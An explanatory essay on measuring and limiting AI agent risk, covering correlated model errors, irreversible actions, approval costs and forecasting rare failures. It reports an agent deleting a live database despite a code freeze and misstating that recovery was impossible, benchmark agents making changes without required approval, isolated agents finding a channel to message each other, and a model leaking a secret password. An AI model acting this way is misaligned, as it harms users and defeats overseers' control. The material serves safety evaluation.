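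In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the models seem almost interchangeable. The models answered 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus about events that had already happened, so some models may have seen the outcomes in training. All three models were right with extreme confidence on 27% of the questions, which suggests they had seen some of the outcomes. Without those questions, the average correlation was still 0.78, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

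The way the study measures error probably inflates the correlation. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss and the correlation is 1, even though nobody has made a mistake. Forecasters who have the same information will share some surprises whatever model they use. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research measured people's errors on similar questions. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

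### Which differences between models help

A company would like to know which differences between models make them fail on different cases. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (September 2026) compared two kinds of difference among 38 models, in what their answers mean and in how they put the answers together. They estimated the second kind with file compression.

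Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers together. Texts with similar phrases in a similar order compress well as a pair. The researchers then scrambled the characters of each answer and repeated the comparison, so they could remove the effect of length and letter frequencies alone. They used what remained to measure how differently the two models construct their answers.

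The more differently two models constructed their answers, according to this compression measure, the fewer wrong answers they shared on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation was negative on all ten but weak, averaging −0.22 after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and meaning. It became about half as strong when they used a better measure of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they controlled for the compression measure.

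Tieman and Markou also picked the 200 most diverse groups of five models out of about 500,000. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally accurate models. That is a useful reduction of about 10%, and a company could get it without first collecting examples of errors. They think the link between diversity and shared errors is weak partly because the models they tested differ so little.

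A voting system can also require a larger majority and send the remaining cases to a person. When four out of five votes were required, the diverse groups answered fewer questions because they disagreed more often. The shop can at least check the cases where the models disagree, but when every model makes the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and nobody gets a warning.

### Making a check more independent

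Giving a checker different information can often improve it more than switching it to a different model. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, an author and a checker that both read only the customer's message will probably accept the claim. A checker that looks up the courier's delivery record may catch the lie, even if it runs on the same model as the author.

A check can also become less independent when the reviewer starts with the agent's decision and a fluent explanation of it, because the reviewer may adopt the agent's assumptions. Ghanem points to an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's answer if they had to form their own judgement before seeing it. The shop could have its staff judge a sample of large refunds before seeing the agent's decisions, though each one would take a little longer.

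Nogueira and colleagues' results support using a second model from another company as a check, but coming from a different company is weak evidence that its errors will be independent. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that the models made broadly the same kinds of coding errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, and some also train them on other models' outputs.

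Correcting two systems with the same tests can make both more reliable but also more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs as developers debug them. The developers fix the faults that the tests reveal, but the remaining faults may be ones that the tests can't find in either program. If the shop trains both the author and the checker on last year's refund errors, both may improve while the checker catches a smaller share of the errors the author still makes.

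Fixed rules in ordinary software differ more clearly from a language model. Code can check that an order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price paid and that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. A persuasive message won't change the result. Ghanem points out that tools for detecting memory errors or checking mathematical proofs have the same advantage in software development, because they don't depend on what a model expects the code to do.

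These rules cover only what somebody wrote them to cover. A program that checks the amount can't determine whether a customer deserves the refund. None of these checks will detect that the refund policy itself is unfair, so Ghanem argues that whoever is responsible for the system's purpose has to review the specification.

To find out how independent a check is, the shop has to test it on errors the author really made. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on those errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the refund example, the ratio is 60% ÷ 5%, or 12. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems which write, defend and attack software share blind spots across all three jobs, and proposes the ratio as a way to test this.

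With an error rate of 1%, staff would have to audit about 5,000 decisions to collect 50 errors. If the checker missed 30 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate would be about 45% to 74%, which is wide but easily rules out 5%. The shop can't use only the errors the checker has already caught, because its miss rate on those is zero. Complaints are a biased source too, since customers seldom complain about a refund that was too generous. The shop would have to repeat the test after a major update to either agent.

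Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on software and its failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

For a refund agent, even a rough measurement can change which checker the shop should buy. Suppose a second checker misses 20% of planted errors, four times the first checker's rate, and 20% of this author's errors. The first checker would look better in a supplier's comparison based on planted errors, but in the shop it would let through 60 wrong refunds a month, compared with 20 for the second.

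## Losses that cannot be undone

The shop can often repair an error that gets past every check, for example by asking a customer to return a wrong refund or apologising for a rude email. A loss is irreversible if no later action or spending can undo it, as with a deleted file with no copy, a patient's death or the failure of a business. The product model assigns a value to such a loss and adds it to the others. That may be reasonable for a lost file, but not for a loss that ends the activity, because good and bad results can then no longer even out over time.

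### One sequence and many parallel ones

Suppose 100 shops, each with $50,000 in the bank, use agents like agent B for a month. Each shop has an independent 1% chance of a bad month that costs $200,000. On average, one shop closes. An insurer that covered all 100 would expect to pay $200,000, or $2,000 per shop, as the product model predicts. A single shop that used agent B for 100 months would also expect one bad month if it could stay open throughout, but the first bad month would put it out of business, leaving no later months to offset the loss. The chance of this happening within the 100 months is 63%.

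When gains and losses compound, an average can mislead even if no single loss is disastrous. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) discusses a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. A player who starts with $100 has $105 on average after one toss. After 100 tosses the mean is $100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150. But the median player gets 50 heads and 50 tails. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median player ends with $100 × 0.9^50, or about 52 cents.

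Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. More than half of the mean comes from the one player in 62,000 who gets at least 71 heads.

The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann distinguish the ensemble average, taken over many players in parallel, from the time average, taken over one player's ever longer sequence of tosses. They call a quantity ergodic, in their use of the word, if the two averages agree. In this game, mean wealth grows by 5% a toss but a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss in the long run, so the averages differ. Peters and Gell-Mann propose that people should maximise growth over time, which here means refusing to play.

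If the player instead wins $50 or loses $40 on every toss, whatever their wealth, both averages give a gain of $5 a toss. The product model also treats losses as fixed amounts to add up. This works well for small refunds, since one wrong refund doesn't change the size of the next. It works much less well for an agent that invests a fixed share of a company's capital, because every loss leaves less to invest.

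Even when the two averages agree, a player can run out of money before the game ends. In *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, Collins simulated 10,000 players of the fixed-dollar game, each starting with $100. After 100 tosses, 87% were ahead, and the mean wealth across all players was $609. But 54% had fallen below zero at some point, and they would never have collected the average gain if they had had to stop when their money ran out.

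### What expected utility already covers

Peters and Gell-Mann offer growth over time as a replacement for expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. In that theory, a person gives each outcome a utility, a measure of how much it matters to them, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Several economists reply that expected utility theory could already handle these gambles.

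Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility makes no assumption about time averages and applies even to a choice that one person makes once. In a long game, it should apply to the final outcome, not to each round in isolation. A person with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, would refuse the coin toss. Collins calculates that one toss lowers expected utility from 4.61 to 4.55.

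Maximising growth and maximising logarithmic utility also give the same answer when an investor divides money between shares and a safe asset, as Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows. Under a standard model of share prices, the best choice is:

share of wealth in stocks = extra return on stocks ÷ (risk aversion × variance of return)

Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. If stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%, the growth-maximising investor should hold 125% of their wealth in stocks, borrowing the extra 25%. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 should hold about 42%. Under expected utility, the right holding depends on the investor's risk aversion, whereas under growth maximisation it is 125% for everyone.

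Doctor and colleagues also describe a case in which that advice is terrible. A player starts with $10,000 and has three rounds. Option A divides the player's wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Option B multiplies it by ten in every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. Option B leaves the player with $10 million 99.97% of the time, yet option A has the higher average growth rate because the unlikely division is so large. Maximizing logarithmic utility would also mean choosing A, so the example counts against that too, but expected utility theory allows other utility functions. A growth rate describes what happens over a very long run, and few real decisions last that long.

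Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, conclude that the attack on expected utility rests on a misunderstanding of it. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, in their *Reply* (2023), answer that the two approaches make different predictions in laboratory experiments, and that their own has performed well. That part of the dispute is about how people choose, so it doesn't settle how a company should choose.

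The economists are right that Peters and Gell-Mann have not refuted expected utility. But both sides reject expected money as a general guide, and the product model calculates expected money. A shop that approves an agent's actions one at a time, because each has a positive expected payoff, is mistakenly adding up dollars action by action instead of applying utility to the final outcome of the sequence. It could safely weight outcomes by their probabilities if it listed "closed in month 30" as one of them and judged how bad that would be.

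Expected monetary value is a good guide for anyone who can share risks widely. Peters and Gell-Mann accept this for members of a large group that pools its resources, and a chain with 1,000 shops is close to such a group. Some losses, such as a patient's death, can't be pooled. An insurer can pay the family, but the surviving patients can't restore the life.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose each action has the same small chance p of causing an irreversible loss, independently of the others. Then:

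chance of at least one irreversible loss in N actions = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of actions | Expected losses if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

An agent that avoids disaster in 99.99% of its actions is more likely than not to cause at least one disaster over 10,000 actions. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a disaster rate per action about 100 times lower.

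For a small number of actions, the expected number of losses is almost the same as the chance of at least one, so multiplying error rate by consequence causes no problem. The two figures diverge as the number of actions grows. Over 100,000 actions the product model predicts ten losses, but if a loss closes the shop for good, only one can happen. A manager who sees only the expected loss per action may still not notice that closure is almost certain.

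An organization can keep operating after many kinds of irreversible loss. If an agent at a photo storage company deletes one customer's album, the company carries on and may lose other albums later. Expected loss is a sensible measure here, provided the company counts the harm to its customers and not just the compensation it pays.

The same average risk can also produce very different numbers of survivors. Take 100 shops whose agents each perform 10,000 actions, with an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per action. If every shop faces exactly that risk, about 37 finish unharmed. If ten shops face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the others face none, about 90 finish unharmed, because most of the risk from the ten dangerous agents falls on shops that have already failed.

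Concentrating risk in a few actions within every shop doesn't have this benefit. If each shop has ten actions with a 10% chance of disaster and no risk in the rest, about 35 shops finish unharmed, slightly fewer than with an even spread. But a shop that can identify the ten actions can give them to a person. Identifying them may be hard, since *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) found no task on which an agent did damage in every run.

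### The value of waiting

Irreversible actions also remove the chance to use information that arrives later, which matters even to someone who can absorb the loss and cares only about the average outcome. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed this argument in 1974, with the destruction of natural environments as a leading example. A developer who builds in a valley this year can't bring the wilderness back after learning next year that it was worth more than the buildings, whereas waiting would have left both choices open. Economists call the value of keeping such choices open option value.

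Suppose an agent proposes to delete old records that cost the shop $600 a year to store. The shop will need them for at most two more years. There is a 10% chance that a tax audit next year will require them, and in that case not having them would cost $8,000. The shop will learn at the end of this year whether there will be an audit. Compared with keeping the records for both years, its choices are worth:

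| | No audit (90%) | Audit (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $1,200 | −$6,800 | $400 |
| Keep for both years | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a year, then delete if there is no audit | $600 | $0 | $540 |

Deleting the records now saves $1,200 against an expected loss of $800, so a manager who compared only deleting and keeping them would approve the deletion. But waiting has an expected value $140 higher than deleting now. Expected value gives the right answer here once the manager includes the option to act later, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

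Waiting is worthwhile only because the shop will know more next year. If it wouldn't, it should delete the records today. It should also delete them today if storage cost more than about $727 a year, because the delay would then cost more than the information is worth. If the shop could restore the records for $50, deleting them now would be worth $1,135, because an audit would no longer be a disaster. A cheap backup therefore lets the agent act sooner and more safely.

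The same reasoning applies to the order of an agent's actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider a user who changes their mind while an agent is working. If the agent has only read files or made changes it can reverse, it can go back and follow the new instructions. If it has emailed 200 guests the wrong date, it can send a correction, but this has some downside. If it has made an irreversible payment for the wrong thing, it can't fully satisfy the user however well it plans. Zhai and colleagues prove this, although the proof follows directly from their definitions of reversible and irreversible actions.

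They tested a method that goes back only to the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions. In about 1,000 runs with simulated tools, it produced results about as good as restarting the task, while discarding about a fifteenth as much finished work. They also suggest arranging tasks so that irreversible steps come late. For example, an agent booking a trip can settle the dates and the hotel before it buys a non-refundable ticket, though the fare may go up in the meantime.

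### What an agent can undo

To apply any of this, a company has to know which of its agent's actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) classifies 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to files, databases and other services.

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 (62%) |
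| R1 | The agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 (6%) |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known, limited cost | 18 (3%) |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7%) |
| R4 | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | 115 (21%) |

More than half of the 203 tools that change something are classed as irreversible. But these labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft. Sufi rated 67 tools as less reversible than the draft did and six as more reversible. The draft listed 31 of the sampled tools as exactly restorable, while Sufi put only two tools in that class.

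One reviewer who had seen the AI's suggestions can't show which set of labels is right, but the disagreement shows how much the labels depend on assumptions. For example, if an edit to a shared document sends a colleague a notification, the reviewer has to decide whether someone outside the agent's control has now seen the change. Under the draft rules, an incidental notification usually doesn't count against the edit, but a reviewer who counts it will call the edit irreversible.

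Recovery also depends on what happens after the agent acts. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's. Merging the two versions kept the later work, but a person had to decide what to keep when both edits were on the same line. In another experiment, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor disappeared in all three. A company therefore has to test recovery under realistic conditions rather than assume that an action is reversible because the software has an undo button.

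Some acts can't be undone even if the data are restored. Khurdi separates damage that an agent's tools can't reverse, such as deleting a record or sending a message, from acts that break a rule of the organisation. In one of his test tasks, a change to a company's computer systems needs a review board's approval. An agent that makes the change without it can set the status field back, but the change still went ahead without permission. In the refund shop, a customer might return a $2,000 refund that the agent issued without a manager's approval. A check of the final balance would then show nothing wrong, but the shop would have learned that its approval rule doesn't stop the agent.

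The harm from such an act depends on what happened before someone reversed it. A system change that ran for ten minutes without approval may have broken nothing. It should still be recorded even though the data are intact, but it should not be rated as severely as a deleted database.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and running software. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that it could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and wrote that it worked.

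Lemkin's account isn't an audit of every record, but it makes the case poor evidence of permanent data loss. Nobody could undo the agent's breach of the freeze, however. The case also shows why a company shouldn't rely on an agent's judgement of what is reversible. This agent was too pessimistic, which could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could recover. Another agent might delete something because it wrongly believes there is a backup.

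### How often agents act irreversibly

A count of tools doesn't show how often agents use them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from a random sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. By the same method, 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way.

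The 0.8% is much lower than the 21% of tools in the irreversible class, partly because agents spend most of their time on tasks such as reading files and editing code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and each long coding session adds many actions to the sample. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each action from its context alone. It couldn't distinguish real use from tests, so some of the financial trades in the data may never have taken place. Classifying actions one by one can also miss harm that comes from a combination of them. Deleting either a backup or the original is harmless while the other copy exists, but an agent that deletes both has destroyed the data.

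If the irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. Most would be correct and do no harm. But if 1% of them were mistakes, an agent would make an irreversible mistake in one of every 12,500 actions overall. That is close to the 1 in 10,000 used above, and a busy agent would be likely to make one within weeks. Few such mistakes would ruin a company. An email to the wrong customer is usually only embarrassing, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many of the irreversible actions could do serious damage.

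### Prevention and its cost

Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection and repair can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Repair makes a harmful action less severe, and detection shortens the time it has to do damage. If the loss is complete and permanent as soon as the agent acts, neither helps, and the only way to reduce the risk is to make the harmful action less likely. They prove a version of this for systems that run continuously, showing that the chance of eventually suffering an irreversible disaster depends only on how often the disaster occurs and is the same under every policy for monitoring and intervention.

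The proofs assume that nobody can review an action and stop it before it takes effect. Their conclusion is not surprising given this assumption, but companies can often make the assumption false by adding a delay. A file service can keep deleted files for 30 days, an email program can hold a message for a minute, and a bank can delay a large transfer until the next morning. A reviewer who notices the mistake during the delay can still stop it. A delay isn't always possible, for example when an agent has to respond to a fire alarm or trade in a fast market.

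Detection also helps after an irreversible loss if more could follow. Suppose the photo storage company's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying an album with each action. Over 100,000 actions, it will destroy ten on average. If the company notices the first loss at once and switches the agent off, it will lose at most one album, although it also gives up the agent's later work. Quick detection doesn't help the shop that fails with its first disaster.

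In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, prevention also holds up better than detection as attackers become more capable. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however clever the attacker is, while a system that detects attacks has to improve as attackers do. This advantage lasts only as long as the restriction holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages.

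The obvious way to prevent these losses is to block every action that the agent can't undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Before each change, the software looked for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and refused the change if it found none that was good enough. Across six models and three settings, the block improved the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations.

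The weaker models gained most. A small Llama model's score on airline tasks rose from 0.29 to 0.47, perhaps because the block stopped it from making wrong bookings. The strongest model on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and its score on shop tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A capable agent gets more of its irreversible actions right, so blocking them all prevents more useful work. These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm the block prevented. A company might accept a lower score to avoid one catastrophic deletion, but probably not to avoid a few wrong bookings.

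Pausing to ask is less drastic than refusing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that agents pause when they lack information, can't confirm the current state of a system or don't have permission for a major step. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had permission to act.

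If the software blocked 90% of irreversible mistakes in real use as well, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action would fall to 1 in 100,000. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one disaster would drop from 63% to about 10%. But if the company responded by giving the agent ten times as much work, the chance over those 100,000 actions would be 63% again.

Developers also have little incentive to make agents pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite researchers who found that some tests of web agents score an agent zero whether it stops or leaks a user's credit card number. An agent trained to do well on such a test scores no worse by going ahead than by stopping.

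Asking for approval takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to recordings of 1,209 agent runs without an attacker and found that the agent would have had to ask 1,904 times, nine more than under a plain rule of asking before any change. Only about 15% of the runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption. Saving copies of private files beforehand would have removed just one of the requests.

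In return, the classes caught all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could link to an attack, compared with 18 for the plain rule. The whole improvement came from treating web pages as a route for private data to leak, and a company could add that treatment to a simpler rule. Waghmare and Sufi had hoped the detailed classes would reduce interruptions, but they did not.

Frequent approval requests can also make reviewers miss more mistakes. If 1% of irreversible actions are mistakes, reviewers see an average of one mistake per 100 actions. At $2 per review, each mistake caught costs $200 if they catch them all, but $4,000 if they catch only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands late in a session. Spending $4,000 is reasonable to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but far too much to stop a misaddressed newsletter.

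Reversibility therefore can't replace an estimate of the stakes, as Waghmare and Sufi themselves stress. A typo in a sent email can't be undone, but it does almost no harm. A hospital that loses access to patient records for an hour may be able to restore its computers, but the harm to a patient who needed treatment in that hour may be permanent. The refund shop could keep deleted records for 30 days and let its agent send routine emails unsupervised, but require a person's approval for any action that would destroy the last copy of a record.

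## Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose the shop tests a file-management agent on 1,000 clean-up jobs, and it never deletes anything the shop needed. The observed error rate is zero, so the product model gives an expected harm of zero, even if a wrong deletion could destroy the customer database. But the true rate may be above zero, and if a failure is severe enough, even a tiny rate can mean large expected harm.

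### The rule of three

If the agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

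highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an AI system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 3,000 failures.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
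| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few tests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this case to argue against letting an agent work alone after ten approved actions, since ten are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The last row is roughly what the shop would need for at most a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster over 10,000 actions.

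Test sets for AI models are usually much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of harmful requests. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 313 requests will reveal no failures 73% of the time. Lowering that to 5% takes about 3,000 requests, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. Butler and Finelli had similarly concluded that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates for life-critical software. Evidence for a rate of one failure per billion hours, for example, would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

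Calculating expected harm requires an estimate of the failure rate, not just an upper limit. The estimate is an average over all the rates that could be true, so it depends on what the shop believed before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely, the average after 1,000 clean tests is about 1 in 1,000. Another common convention, which counts half a failure when there were none, gives about 1 in 2,000. For a $20 error, the expected loss is 2 cents or 1 cent per action, a difference too small to matter. For the loss of a $1 million database, it is $1,000 or $500 per action, and the shop has no data for choosing between the two estimates.

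The rule also assumes independent tests. Agent B from the first section gets everything wrong in one month out of 100. If the shop tested it 1,000 times in an ordinary month, it would pass every test, and the rule would put its error rate below 0.3% when the long-run rate is 1%. All the tests in one month amount to a single test of whether that month is bad. The shop would need about 300 clean months to support a rate of at most one bad month in 100.

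A reported failure rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate unless the developer also reports the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found claims by developers that omitted this number. It also points out that repeated attempts at one task can't simply be counted as independent tests.

### Agents that do damage only some of the time

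Repeating a task gives useful information about that task, because an agent that behaves well once may not do so again. Khurdi's benchmark, published in August 2026, measures how often a single run would miss a failure. Khurdi gave nine models 20 simulated office tasks in customer service and IT support. Each model generally ran each task 8 to 32 times, for 2,128 runs in total. After each run, ordinary software compared the database with its starting state and checked for harmful changes outside what the task allowed.

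Every model family did damage on the task in which a system change needs a review board's approval:

| Model | Runs with damage | Chance that a single run looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 of 32 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 16 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% |

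A tester would need about 18 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. The smallest model did damage on seven of the 20 tasks, and each of the four most capable models did damage on only one. More capable models therefore seem to do damage on fewer tasks, but a tester who tries each task once is likely to miss the remaining damage.

Khurdi also averaged over all the model-task pairs that had produced damage. Among the 13 pairs from models used to develop the benchmark, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time. For models kept out of development, the figure was 57.5%, but it rests on five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance.

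These figures don't estimate how often agents do damage at work. Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage some of the time, since tasks that always or never went wrong wouldn't have helped answer the question. The averages also leave out pairs whose damage is too rare to have shown up. Many of the pairs with no recorded damage were run eight times, and eight clean runs are compatible with a damage rate of up to 31%. No pair failed every time, but Khurdi calculates that with only five pairs from the held-out models, up to 45% of damaging pairs could still fail every time.

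### Forecasting from near misses

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how likely a model was to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request every time and one that complies once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly both pass a single test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences in the chance of failure to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

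1. For each query in the test set, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it from the model's own word probabilities if they are looking for one specific answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate.
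3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out what share of the queries scored at least that high, and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that share to the score.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use. For 100,000 queries, that is the score that one query in 100,000 exceeds. Then convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 1 in a million for the top query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. As powers of ten, these are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries:

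| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue informally that language models should follow it, and check the forecasts against data.

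They forecast two main kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in use. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk, the highest chance that any single query produces a harmful answer, can be much lower than aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query does. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

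Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast worst-query risk for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A lognormal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

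Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but a developer who relied on these forecasts would still be too optimistic a third of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In many of these cases, both the forecast and the true probability were probably tiny, since the average forecast was off by less than two percentage points.

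Most of the tests looked for one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier to measure than every possible harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20, and the lognormal forecasts were off by a factor of about 300.

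In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results on real messages marked as toxic in a public dataset of chats. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They explain that the method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of input that turn out to be most dangerous. Suppose one in 5,000 of the shop's requests comes with a forged legal order, which the agent obeys half the time. A test set of 500 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none of these. Its ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary requests, and the line would not account for the 20 or so forged orders among the next 100,000.

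Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. But when they tried it, without a safeguard, on a model that was supposed to keep a password secret, the forecast improved while the model's highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Training a model to make its failures predictable can therefore make it more dangerous unless the training also penalises the failures.

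### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to make failures happen more often during the test and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make it less safe, for example by weakening the internal signal associated with refusing a request. They then sample answers from the altered copy and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

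weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered copy

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 500 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If the altered copy answers harmfully once in ten attempts, the tester would see about 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts. If each of those answers was 1,000 times less likely under the original, each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000.

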